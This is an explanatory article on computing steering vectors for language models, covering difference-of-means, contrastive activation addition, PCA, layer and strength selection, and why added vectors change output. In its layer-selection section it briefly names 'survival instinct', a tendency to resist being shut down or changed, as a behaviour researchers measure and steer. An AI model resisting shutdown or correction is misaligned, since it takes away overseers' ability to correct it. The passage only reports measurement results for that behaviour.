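# Computing steering vectors from recorded activations, and how they differ from training-based control

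## What is a steering vector, and what is it an alternative to?

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it generates text, usually to change a property of the whole answer, such as its topic, sentiment or style. In an example from *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024), adding a vector for positive sentiment shifts the model's answer to "How is the weather?" towards something like "The weather is great!" Researchers call this practice activation engineering, or sometimes representation engineering. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), its appeal is that it usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes little compute to apply.

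There are two main ways to get a steering vector. One is to find its entries by training. The other is to run example texts through the model, record the numbers it computes along the way, and subtract the average for other texts from the average for texts in the wanted style. The second method takes little compute because it needs no training.

### From text to the residual stream

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it is usually a whole word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

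The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a row of numbers) from a large table. The vector's length, d, is fixed for a given model: 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in Alpaca-7B (the model Konen and colleagues used) and 12,288 in GPT-3.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, there may be a dozen layers or close to a hundred, and each one does two things. Its attention block mixes in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, giving more weight to some than to others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired": at the word "it", the largest weights fall on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to. The feedforward block then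 transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. If x is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, the layer computes

m = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = m + feedforward(m)

and passes x′ to the next layer. This is a simplified form of the equations in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.

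The running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, a view set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the opposite, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the scores into direct contributions from each component. A vector added from outside enters the sum just as a layer's output does.

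### Recording an activation and adding a vector

Here, an activation is the list of d numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. Papers also call it a "hidden state" or "representation". Recording an activation means copying those numbers while the model processes a text. For Alpaca-7B, Konen and colleagues count 33 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so a full recording of one token contains about 135,000 numbers. The activation at the last word of a restaurant review depends on the whole review, because attention in each layer can mix in information from the earlier words.

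The program adds the steering vector at the same place. It runs the model up to one layer, adds the vector multiplied by a number λ (the steering strength) to the activation there, and runs the remaining layers on the changed values. The user has to choose both the layer and λ. The model's weights don't change, so switching the addition off restores the original model exactly.

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, and copy or change its activations. The maker of a proprietary model offers only an app or a programming interface, which normally accepts text and returns text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* notes that the method does not work through such an interface unless the provider stores and exposes the intermediate activations. The provider can still steer its own model.

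### Forward passes and gradient training

A forward pass is one run of a text through the model, from embeddings to probabilities. It uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computations, without changing them. Recording activations takes one forward pass per example text. Adding a steering vector takes no extra passes, because it is done during the passes the model already runs to generate text.

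Gradient training alters numbers to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the desired one. It first runs a forward pass on a training example and computes the loss. For language models, the usual loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the correct next token. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each number being trained rose slightly. It shifts each number a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The backward pass and bookkeeping require a lot of extra computation and memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, report that training all of GPT-3's 175 billion weights took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, while the weights alone take up 350 gigabytes.

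Training can adjust the model's own weights, a small set of extra parameters, or the entries of a steering vector. Even a vector computed "without training" depends on earlier training, because the recorded activations come from a model that has already undergone an enormous amount of gradient training.

### Four other ways to control what a model writes

Prompting changes only the input, for example by appending "Write the answer in a positive manner" to a question. It needs no data beyond the instruction and perhaps a few worked examples.

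Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights by continuing gradient training on texts of the desired kind. The data may be plain text from a new domain or pairs of instructions and responses. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe collections with millions of such pairs.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to an existing weight matrix. It uses the same kind of data as full fine-tuning, but in GPT-3 Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

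Reward-based training changes a model's weights, or an attachment such as LoRA, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It uses prompts and judgements of the model's responses. A judgement can be a choice between two responses, made by a person or another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

Steering is closer to prompting than to the other three. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt also leaves the weights unchanged; it changes the context and the activations, and its effect ends with the conversation. A steering vector changes the activations directly rather than through words. Its λ can take any value, whereas the strength of a prompt changes in steps, such as from "positive" to "very positive". A user can also write a prompt and add a vector at the same time.

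### What counts as style

In linguistics, style is roughly how a text conveys its content. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) mention word choice, sentence structure, figurative language and the arrangement of sentences as elements of style in *Text Style Transfer*, a review of earlier methods. To illustrate formality, they contrast "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!", which suits a friend, with a professional email proposing a meeting at the same time. Computer scientists mostly use a looser, data-driven definition, in which a style is any attribute recorded by the labels in a collection of texts. This includes positive or negative sentiment and the author's gender and political slant.

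Konen and colleagues use "style" in the looser sense. Their styles are sentiment in Yelp restaurant reviews, six basic emotions in Reddit comments, and Shakespearean versus modern English. Only the last is clearly a style in the linguist's sense. Hu, Lee and colleagues concede that changing a sentence's sentiment arguably changes its meaning. This seems right, since turning a review from praise to complaint changes the reviewer's claim about the restaurant. Success with sentiment is therefore rather weak evidence that a method can control register or an author's manner. Konen and colleagues call for more work on writing style, since most of their experiments concern sentiment and emotion.

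Steering also differs from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a given text in another style. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a successful transfer must change the style, keep the content, and read as if a person had written it. A steered model usually answers a question from scratch, so it has no original content to preserve. Scoring only the sentiment of the answer does not show whether the substance has changed as well.

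Separating style from content is difficult even in principle, because the two occur together in real texts. Hu, Lee and colleagues give the example of pizza, which most people like. Reviews that mention pizza therefore tend to be positive, and a method that learns positive sentiment from them may also learn to mention pizza. Style is easier to separate in images, because changing one pixel hardly affects what a viewer sees, while changing one word can alter the meaning of a sentence. Image networks also keep content and style in different layers more than text models do.

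Konen and colleagues added a vector for positive sentiment, computed from Yelp reviews, and asked the model what a day in a typical family looked like in 1980. The answer was cheerful but largely about food, with a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners. The vector had captured the subject matter of restaurant reviews along with their tone. A vector computed from their Shakespeare collection should have less of this problem, because the collection pairs each old sentence with a modern version of the same content.

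### Where the idea came from

Vector arithmetic in neural networks predates the language models it is now used to steer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the vectors from word2vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, captures some analogies. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". By 2016 computer vision researchers were doing something similar with image generators. Shifting a face's internal vector along a "smile" direction produced a smiling face. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes its method as part of this line of work.

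*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) applied vector arithmetic to sentences. For each sentence, the researchers used gradient training to find a vector that made a frozen GPT-2 reproduce it. They then subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones. Adding a large enough multiple of this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model produce "the desserts were very tasty."

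In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues removed the need for training with a method called activation addition. It records a model's activations for two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set from the other, and adds the result to the model's activations while it continues a third text. Their model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when no vector was added, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

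A vector from a single pair of prompts can reflect incidental features of their wording. Konen and colleagues replaced the pair with collections of labelled texts, so that the vector represents a category such as joy instead of a contrast between two words. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 open model that is now small and dated. They also built vectors from trained ones, following Subramani and colleagues, for the same styles and model, which allows a direct comparison.

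## How is a style vector computed from labelled texts?

The method starts with texts that are each labelled with a style, such as joy, anger or sadness. The user picks one label as the target. A program runs each text through the model once and records the activations at a chosen layer i. This gives one vector per token, so the program averages them into one vector per text (pooling). It then averages the vectors of all texts that share a label. The style vector is the average for the target label minus the average for the other labels.

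Konen and colleagues write this difference of means as

v(s) = ā(s) − ā(S∖s)

where s is the target style, S is the set of all styles in the collection, and S∖s means every style in S except s. The bar stands for an average over texts. All the quantities belong to layer i, and another layer has a different vector. When the model answers a prompt x, the program changes the activation a(x) at that layer to

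â(x) = a(x) + λ v(s)

At λ = 1, the shift equals the difference between the two averages, so an activation at the average of the other styles would move to the average of the target style. A negative λ shifts activations in the opposite direction. If the collection has only two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, the vector for one label is minus the vector for the other, so computing one is enough.

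The pseudocode below follows an outline in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute. It adds the pooling step and steers only one layer.

```
BUILD THE VECTOR
for each label y:
    for each text x with label y:
        run the model on x and save the activations at layer i
        a[x] = average of those activations over the tokens of x
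    mean[y] = average of a[x] over the texts with label y
contrast = average of mean[y] over all labels except the target
v = mean[target] - contrast

USE THE VECTOR
for each new token:
    run the model up to layer i
    add lambda * v to the activation
    run the remaining layers and pick the next token
```

Programs usually add the vector in a hook, a small function that runs every time a layer produces its output. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, prints its hook in full, and the central operation is a single addition. The program can record the stream as it enters a layer, as activation addition does, or as it leaves, as in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). Either works, as long as the program later adds the vector at the same point.

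### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose a model's activations have only three (d = 3). Suppose also that the collection holds six texts, two per label, and that the program has already pooled each text's activations.

| Label | Activations of the two texts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Anger | (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |
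| Sadness | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Joy is the target. The contrast mean lies halfway between anger and sadness, at (0.5, 1.5, 1), so the vector is

(3, 1, 1) − (0.5, 1.5, 1) = (2.5, −0.5, 0)

The third entry of the style vector is zero. The two joyful texts have very different values there (0 and 2), but their average equals that of the other texts, so the two averages cancel when subtracted. With λ = 0.4, the program adds (1, −0.2, 0) to the activation (1, 2, 3), which gives (2, 1.8, 3).

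Now suppose that the collection has three times as many angry texts, six instead of two, with the same average. If every label has equal weight, nothing changes. If every text has equal weight, the contrast mean becomes

(6 × (0, 2, 1) + 2 × (1, 1, 1)) / 8 = (0.25, 1.75, 1)

and the vector moves to (2.75, −0.75, 0). The same activation now ends up at (2.1, 1.7, 3). The new vector points more strongly away from anger and less strongly away from sadness, only because the collection happened to include more angry texts.

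Konen and colleagues define the contrast mean as one average over all texts outside the target style, which gives each text equal weight. The formula of Diallo and colleagues averages each label separately and then averages the results, which gives each label equal weight. The choice can change the contrast mean considerably. Diallo and colleagues' collection of Reddit comments has 17,716 neutral comments and 814 fearful ones. If a joy vector weighted texts equally, neutral comments would make up 51% of the contrast mean and fearful ones 2%. If it weighted labels equally, each group would make up a sixth.

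Diallo and colleagues also warn that their vectors may partly reflect how common each emotion is, because they did not reweight the categories. Under their formula, a rare label has a noisier average but the same weight as a common one, so the warning fits the other weighting better. For steering, weighting labels equally seems the better default, since the number of angry comments in a collection depends mostly on how someone gathered it.

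Another variant includes the target in the subtracted average. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) subtracts the mean over all 171 of its emotions from the mean for each one. With k equally weighted labels, this changes only the vector's length, which becomes (k − 1)/k times that of the target-against-rest vector. The example above would give (1.67, −0.33, 0), two thirds of the original, while with 171 labels the difference is negligible. A larger λ compensates for the shorter vector.

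### What to subtract

The activations of a text reflect much besides its style, including its language, topic and word order. Subtracting a second set of activations removes whatever the two sets have in common. In *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced the method, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues found that adding the activations of a "positive" prompt alone worked less well than adding the difference between two prompts. The variants of the method differ mainly in which activations they subtract.

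Activation addition needs only one pair of prompts and does no pooling. As *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes it, the method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. This gives one vector per position, which the method adds to the activations at matching positions in the user's prompt. The change reaches later tokens through attention.

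This assumes that the two prompts differ only in the desired property. Turner and colleagues subtract the activations for "I hate talking about weddings" from those for "I love talking about weddings", and the resulting vector makes the model talk more about weddings. This is puzzling because the topic appears in both prompts and should largely cancel.

Contrastive activation addition replaces the single pair with hundreds of matched pairs. It comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which other papers often cite under the first author's other surname, as Rimsky et al. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The program makes two copies of the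 question, one ending in "A" and one in "B", and records the activation at the letter in each. If aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the wanted answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ the activation for the other answer, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Panickssery and colleagues report that activations always separate by answer letter, whatever the answers mean. If the wanted answer were always A, the vector would therefore contain the difference between the letters A and B as well as the behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of these question sets in which the wanted answer is equally likely to be A or B, so that difference cancels out in the average.

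This formula looks different from the difference of means, but it gives the same vector, because the terms of a sum can go in any order:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁻

In the example, pairing the two joyful texts with the two angry ones in the order of the table gives the differences (2, 0, −2) and (4, −2, 2). Swapping the partners gives (2, −2, 0) and (4, 0, 0). The mean is (3, −1, 0) in both cases, which is also the difference between the joy and anger averages.

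So the program doesn't need the pairings as input. Matched pairs help only because both averages then contain the same questions, whose contributions cancel. With unmatched texts, the user has to assume that topic, length and vocabulary balance out across the labels, and they often don't. For example, the Yelp vector pulled answers towards food even though both of its averages came from restaurant reviews. Food in general should have cancelled, so the remaining difference was presumably the kind of food talk that goes with praise.

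For style, the natural matched pair is two answers to the same prompt in different styles. *SYNC* (2026), a method for giving a model different personas, pairs an answer that shows the persona with one that shows its counterpart. Hundia and colleagues have the model write both answers, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) to ask for a behaviour in one and its opposite in the other. They then remove the system prompts and run each question and answer through the model again to record the activations, which keeps the wording of the instructions out of the vector.

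Konen and colleagues contrast texts in the target style with texts in all the other styles, which requires only labels, not pairs. The main advantage is that the user doesn't have to know what style the model's answer would otherwise have had. The method also needs only one vector per style, or six for six emotions, whereas a separate vector for every move from one style to another would require n × (n − 1) vectors for n styles, or 30 for six emotions.

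This method assumes that a mixture of the other styles adequately represents text without the target style. Whether it does depends on which labels the collection has. Joy is the only clearly pleasant one of the six basic emotions that Konen and colleagues use, so their joy vector must mix joy with pleasantness in general. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses eight emotions, and its contrast set for joy includes love, excitement and gratitude along with four unpleasant emotions. Its joy vector should therefore capture more of what is particular to joy. Diallo and colleagues add neutral comments to the contrast set, which moves it closer to ordinary text.

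### Principal components instead of means

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead of taking the mean. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. *Representation Engineering* (2023) generally takes 5 to 128 pairs of texts, computes the difference in activations for each pair, normalises the differences and uses their first principal component as the direction.

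A principal component has no natural length or sign, so the program sets its length to 1 and must choose its sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto the component and flips it if the negative ones score higher. Because the length is arbitrary, λ = 1 no longer means a shift by the average distance between the two groups.

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) point out a more serious problem. The first component captures how the differences vary, but steering requires what they have in common. If every pair had the same difference, the mean would equal that difference, while the first component would be undefined because nothing would vary. The two joy–anger differences above, (2, 0, −2) and (4, −2, 2), vary along the direction (1, −1, 2), which is 59 degrees from their mean, (3,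 −1, 0).

The usual remedy is to reverse some of the differences. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) computes a direction from slow to fast reasoning with 4,000 pairs, taking half the differences from slow to fast and half from fast to slow. The two halves then lie on opposite sides of zero, so the largest variation tends to run between them, along the shift. In the example, reversing the second difference gives (2, 0, −2) and (−4, 2, −2). These vary along (6, −2, 0), which is parallel to the mean of the original differences. The match is always exact with two differences and approximate with many. One option in *EasySteer* has a similar effect. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves half the difference and its negative.

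Even with this repair, the component seems to offer little advantage over the mean difference. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the vector v that minimises the average squared distance between aᵢ⁻ + v and aᵢ⁺. The proof is short, since the derivative of that average is zero only when v equals the mean of the differences. Minimising this distance doesn't guarantee good text, and the best vector on average can be poor for a particular example. But when Im and Li compared the two methods on seven behaviours at the same layer of Llama 2, the mean difference steered better on every one.

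Principal components do have a use in cleaning up a mean. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* follows an earlier study that found raw difference-of-means vectors contaminated by things unrelated to emotion. The program runs emotionally neutral texts through the model and finds the main directions in which their activations vary, taking enough components to cover half of the variance. It then removes from each emotion vector the part that lies along those directions. If u₁ to uₖ are the components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

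v − (v·u₁)u₁ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

The result depends on the neutral texts. The original study did not publish its own, so the replication had to build a substitute.

### Which tokens to average

Panickssery's two prompts differ only in the token for the letter, so that is the obvious place to record activations, but a review or a poem has no such token. According to *SYNC*, a persona belongs to a response as a whole rather than to any single token, which is the reason for averaging activations over all the response's tokens. The same reasoning applies to most styles.

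Computing the average requires deciding which tokens to include and how to weight each text. Programs usually process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with extra tokens. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* leaves out these padding tokens, along with special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* averages only from the 50th token onward, because its stories take about that long to establish an emotion, but a ten-word comment is too short for this. Averaging within each text first, as in the pseudocode, gives every text the same weight, whereas averaging all the tokens together would give long texts more weight.

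Hundia and colleagues compare three ways of recording activations for free-form answers. They average the activations over all tokens of the answer, take those at the last token of the answer, or take those at the last token of the prompt, with the system prompt still in place. They test five behaviours on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scores how strongly each steered answer shows the behaviour. With the best layer for each of the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, the scores average 0.89 out of 1 for all tokens, 0.71 for the last token of the answer and 0.95 for the last token of the prompt.

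The last token of the answer is clearly the worst choice. It can attend to the whole answer, but it's often just a full stop, and much of its activation may concern what comes next. Recording before the answer works well, but it needs an instruction that prompts the behaviour. Collections of restaurant reviews or Shakespearean lines have no such instructions, so averaging over tokens is still the sensible default for labelled texts. However, none of the five behaviours is a style, so the comparison could give different results for register or an author's manner.

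### Which layer to use

Konen and colleagues used probes to help choose their layers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a text's label from the activations at one layer. If it predicts the label accurately, the layer contains information about the style. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive review a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

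On 10,000 Yelp sentences, the activations predicted the label with an AUC of at least 0.97 from layer 3 onward and almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20. Shakespearean and modern English were somewhat harder to tell apart, with a maximum AUC of 0.96. For the six emotions, the average was about 0.91 at layers 18 to 20. Trained vectors mostly did less well on the same test, with a maximum of 0.8 for Shakespeare. Emotion was an exception, as the trained vectors scored 0.82 at layer 19 and the activations 0.74 on the 89 comments that had trained vectors. The paper attributes this result to the tiny sample.

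The probing study alone is weak evidence for choosing layers 18 to 20, because nearly every layer scores 0.97 or more. A probe also shows only that the style is readable at a layer, and adding a vector there might still have little effect on the text. Better evidence came from a small preliminary test, in which trained vectors steered best at these three layers. Konen and colleagues then used the same layers for the computed vectors.

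The direct way to find a layer is to steer at each one and measure the effect. Panickssery and colleagues did this with multipliers of −1 and 1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Steering worked best near the middle of the model, at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also chose layers near the middle, 13 for the smaller Llama 2 and 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B, and found that the best layer was much the same across many datasets.

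Earlier layers sometimes work better than middle ones. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a vector for weddings already worked at the first of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective over the remaining layers. One explanation is that layers handle different levels of abstraction, and a topic that a single word can name appears early. If so, earlier layers might also work best for a style that consists mainly of word choice, but none of these sweeps tested such a style.

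A full sweep requires many runs because it varies the strength as well as the layer. Hundia and colleagues consider 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model, and the output of each run has to be judged. They reduce the number of runs with the discriminability index, d′, which requires no steered runs to compute. An earlier study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, had found that behaviours are easier to steer when positive and negative examples separate well along the steering direction. That study compared datasets at a single layer, whereas *Sweep Less, Steer More* compares layers.

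The calculation uses the activations that went into the vector. Let μ be the midpoint between the two averages. For each training text with activation a, the program computes its position along the line between them:

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ)·v / |v|²

On this scale the average of the target texts sits at +1 and the average of the others at −1. The index is the gap between these averages divided by the typical spread around them:

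d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

The gap is always 2, so d′ is large when the texts cluster tightly around their own average. In the worked example with two texts per label, the joyful texts lie at 0.23 and 1.77 and the other four lie between −1.62 and −0.38, so d′ is about 3.1.

For choosing a layer, d′ has two advantages over a probe. First, it measures separation along the vector that the program will add, whereas a probe may rely on any direction that separates the labels. Second, d′ keeps rising as the clusters tighten, so it can still distinguish between layers that all separate the labels perfectly and therefore all have an AUC of 1.

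Hundia and colleagues steer only at the layer with the highest d′, or at each of the top three in turn, and compare the result with the best layer from the full sweep. On multiple-choice questions, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement with 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three achieved 97% with 15 runs. For free-form answers the result depended on where they had recorded:

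| Where the activations come from | Top layer | Best of top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

Some failures don't show up in the medians. For survival instinct, the tendency to resist being shut down or changed, the three top-ranked layers in Llama 3.1 reached a score of 0.50 with averaged tokens, while the best layer reached 0.76. The test sets were also small, with 32 prompts per behaviour for free-form answers. Even so, ranking the layers takes almost no computation once the activations are saved, and trying three layers instead of one reduces the risk of a very poor choice. The formula isn't specific to these behaviours, so for a style vector, texts with other labels can replace the negative examples.

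Other recent methods also choose layers from recorded activations. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measures how well each layer distinguishes seven emotions in two different datasets and smooths the scores over neighbouring layers. It then takes the lower of each layer's two scores, so a layer ranks highly only if it does well on both datasets. *TopoSteer* (2026) scores each layer by how the pair differences are spread, then adds a separate vector at each of the highest-scoring layers.

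### How large λ should be

The steering has no visible effect if λ is too small and ruins the text if λ is too large. When Konen and colleagues asked for a review of a pair of headphones, the answer was still fluent at λ = 1.2, but at 1.9 the model only repeated the word "great". They found that the threshold varied with the prompt and the style. Their examples use 0.8 for modern English and 1.6 for Shakespearean, and they suggest that modern English needs less because the model already writes that way.

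*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains part of this with a simplified mathematical model of a language model, in which each concept is a set of tokens. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those in it, so at some strengths the target tokens are still becoming more likely while the others are becoming less likely. At higher strengths, the probability concentrates on the few tokens that the vector favours most, which is consistent with the endless "great". The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, so no single λ can be ideal for every prompt. Real concepts are not simply sets of tokens, but experiments on eleven actual language models support the theory's main predictions.

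Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because their effect depends on the length of the vector and the typical length of the activations at that layer. Turner and colleagues call coefficients between 3 and 15 typical for activation addition, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly use 1 or 2. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* addresses this problem by scaling each vector to length 1 and multiplying it by the median length of the activations at its layer, so a strength of 0.3 adds a vector about 30% as long as a typical activation. The paper's code also steadily reduces the strength towards the later layers.

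The number of steered layers matters just as much. Konen and colleagues steer three layers with λ around 1. Diallo and colleagues steer every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, adding each layer's own vector, and find that a λ of about 0.15 is a good compromise. Above 0.35, the text often became incoherent.

Part of the reason is that the vectors added at each layer accumulate in the residual stream. Steering three layers at λ = 1 adds three full vectors, while steering all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B at λ = 0.15 adds the equivalent of 4.8.

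The vectors also overlap. The difference between joyful and other texts at layer 20 includes most of the difference at layer 19, because layer 20 only adds to the stream. A program that makes the full shift at layer 19 has therefore already made most of the shift for layer 20, and a second full shift would overshoot. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers several layers with vectors from a different source, describes a related effect. After a push at a single layer, later layers may partly reverse it. Repeated pushes in a consistent direction prevent this, so each can be smaller.

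In practice, people find λ by trial. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers that had worked in earlier research, with five questions for each combination of strength and layer. It discards combinations whose answers average below 75 for coherence and keeps the one whose answers show the wanted trait most strongly. Then it searches up to 0.5 on either side of that strength in steps of 0.1, with the same coherence minimum. The search stops early if a combination scores at least 90 for the trait and meets that minimum. The right strength varies a lot between prompts, so a careful user would test the chosen value on more than five questions.

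## Why does a difference of averages change what a model writes?

The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each property of a text, such as its topic or mood, by a direction in the space of its activations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a layer as a weighted sum of "feature vectors", one per property. In symbols, an activation is

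a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

where f₁ to fₖ are fixed vectors and each number c gives the intensity of one property in the text at hand.

Chris Olah describes two parts of the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Under "composition as addition", a model represents informally written feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. Under "intensity as scaling", the vector for Monday is shorter than usual when a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous. If both held exactly, adding the vector for informal style would make a model write informally, and λ would set how informal the writing is.

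*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. Steering with a joy vector requires only the weak version, provided that joy is one of the linear features at the chosen layer.

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch calls the linear representation hypothesis widely believed folk wisdom and finds at least three distinct meanings of "linear" in the literature. For steering, the most important distinction is between a classifier being able to read a property from the activations and an added vector being able to produce that property.

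### What averaging cancels

If activations are weighted sums, the difference of means is also a weighted sum. Writing c̄⁺ for a property's average intensity in the target texts and c̄⁻ for its average in the contrast set,

v = (c̄₁⁺ − c̄₁⁻)f₁ + … + (c̄ₖ⁺ − c̄ₖ⁻)fₖ

A property disappears from v if its average is the same in both sets. *Steering large language models* (Wendler, 2024) applies the same reasoning to multilingual models. It treats an activation as the sum of a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder. Subtracting the source language's part from the target language's gives a vector that switches the language but keeps the concept.

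Suppose joyful reviews have average intensities of 5 for joy, 4 for food and 10 for English, and the other reviews have 1, 3 and 10. The style vector is then 4 times the joy vector plus 1 times the food vector, because the English intensities cancel. Changing the strength λ scales both parts equally, so getting joy without food requires a better-matched contrast set.

Even well-matched sets of texts differ somewhat by chance. If an entry of the activations has standard deviation σ and each set has n independent texts, the error in that entry of v is about σ√(2/n). This is 1.4σ with one text per set and 0.1σ with 200.

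The remaining question is why adding v affects the output. The blocks in later layers take information from the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices. Each row w of such a matrix produces one number, w·a. Leaving normalisation aside, steering changes this number to

w·(a + λv) = w·a + λ(w·v)

The number w·v is the average of w·a over the target texts minus its average over the contrast set. At λ = 1, steering therefore shifts each w·a by the average difference between joyful texts and the others. This gives later layers some of the input they would receive if the text so far had been joyful. Since the tone of a text helps to predict its next words, a model trained on prediction has presumably learned to continue joyful text joyfully, and the steered model continues its text in the same way.

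### Why the best classifier is the wrong vector to add

The weights of a linear classifier trained on the same activations also form a vector. One well-known method, inference-time intervention, uses such a vector for steering. But classifying a text and moving its activation are different tasks that generally require different vectors.

Suppose that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Let Δ = μ₊ − μ₋, and let m be the midpoint between the means. If the groups are equally large, the best classifier picks the group under which the activation is more probable. It computes

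log [p₊(a) / p₋(a)] = ½(a − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ₋) − ½(a − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ₊)

The terms that are quadratic in a cancel because both groups have the same Σ, which leaves

log [p₊(a) / p₋(a)] = (Σ⁻¹Δ)·(a − m)

The classifier's weights are Σ⁻¹Δ. The steering vector v must satisfy μ₋ + v = μ₊, so v = Δ. Because the groups have the same spread, adding v moves one group's whole distribution, as well as its mean, onto the other's.

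If Δ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 4), the second entry has four times the variance of the first. The classifier's weights are then (1, 0.25), which point 31 degrees away from Δ. The table compares the two directions. Its last row gives the distance left between the means after the best possible step along each direction. The initial distance is 1.41.

| | Classifier direction (1, 0.25) | Mean difference (1, 1) |
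|---|---|---|
| Texts classified correctly | 71% | 67% |
| Distance left to the target mean | 0.73 | 0 |

The groups differ by as much in the second entry as in the first, but the classifier gives the second little weight because it is noisy and so less useful for telling which group a text belongs to. Steering along the classifier's weights therefore moves the first entry slightly too far and leaves most of the difference in the second.

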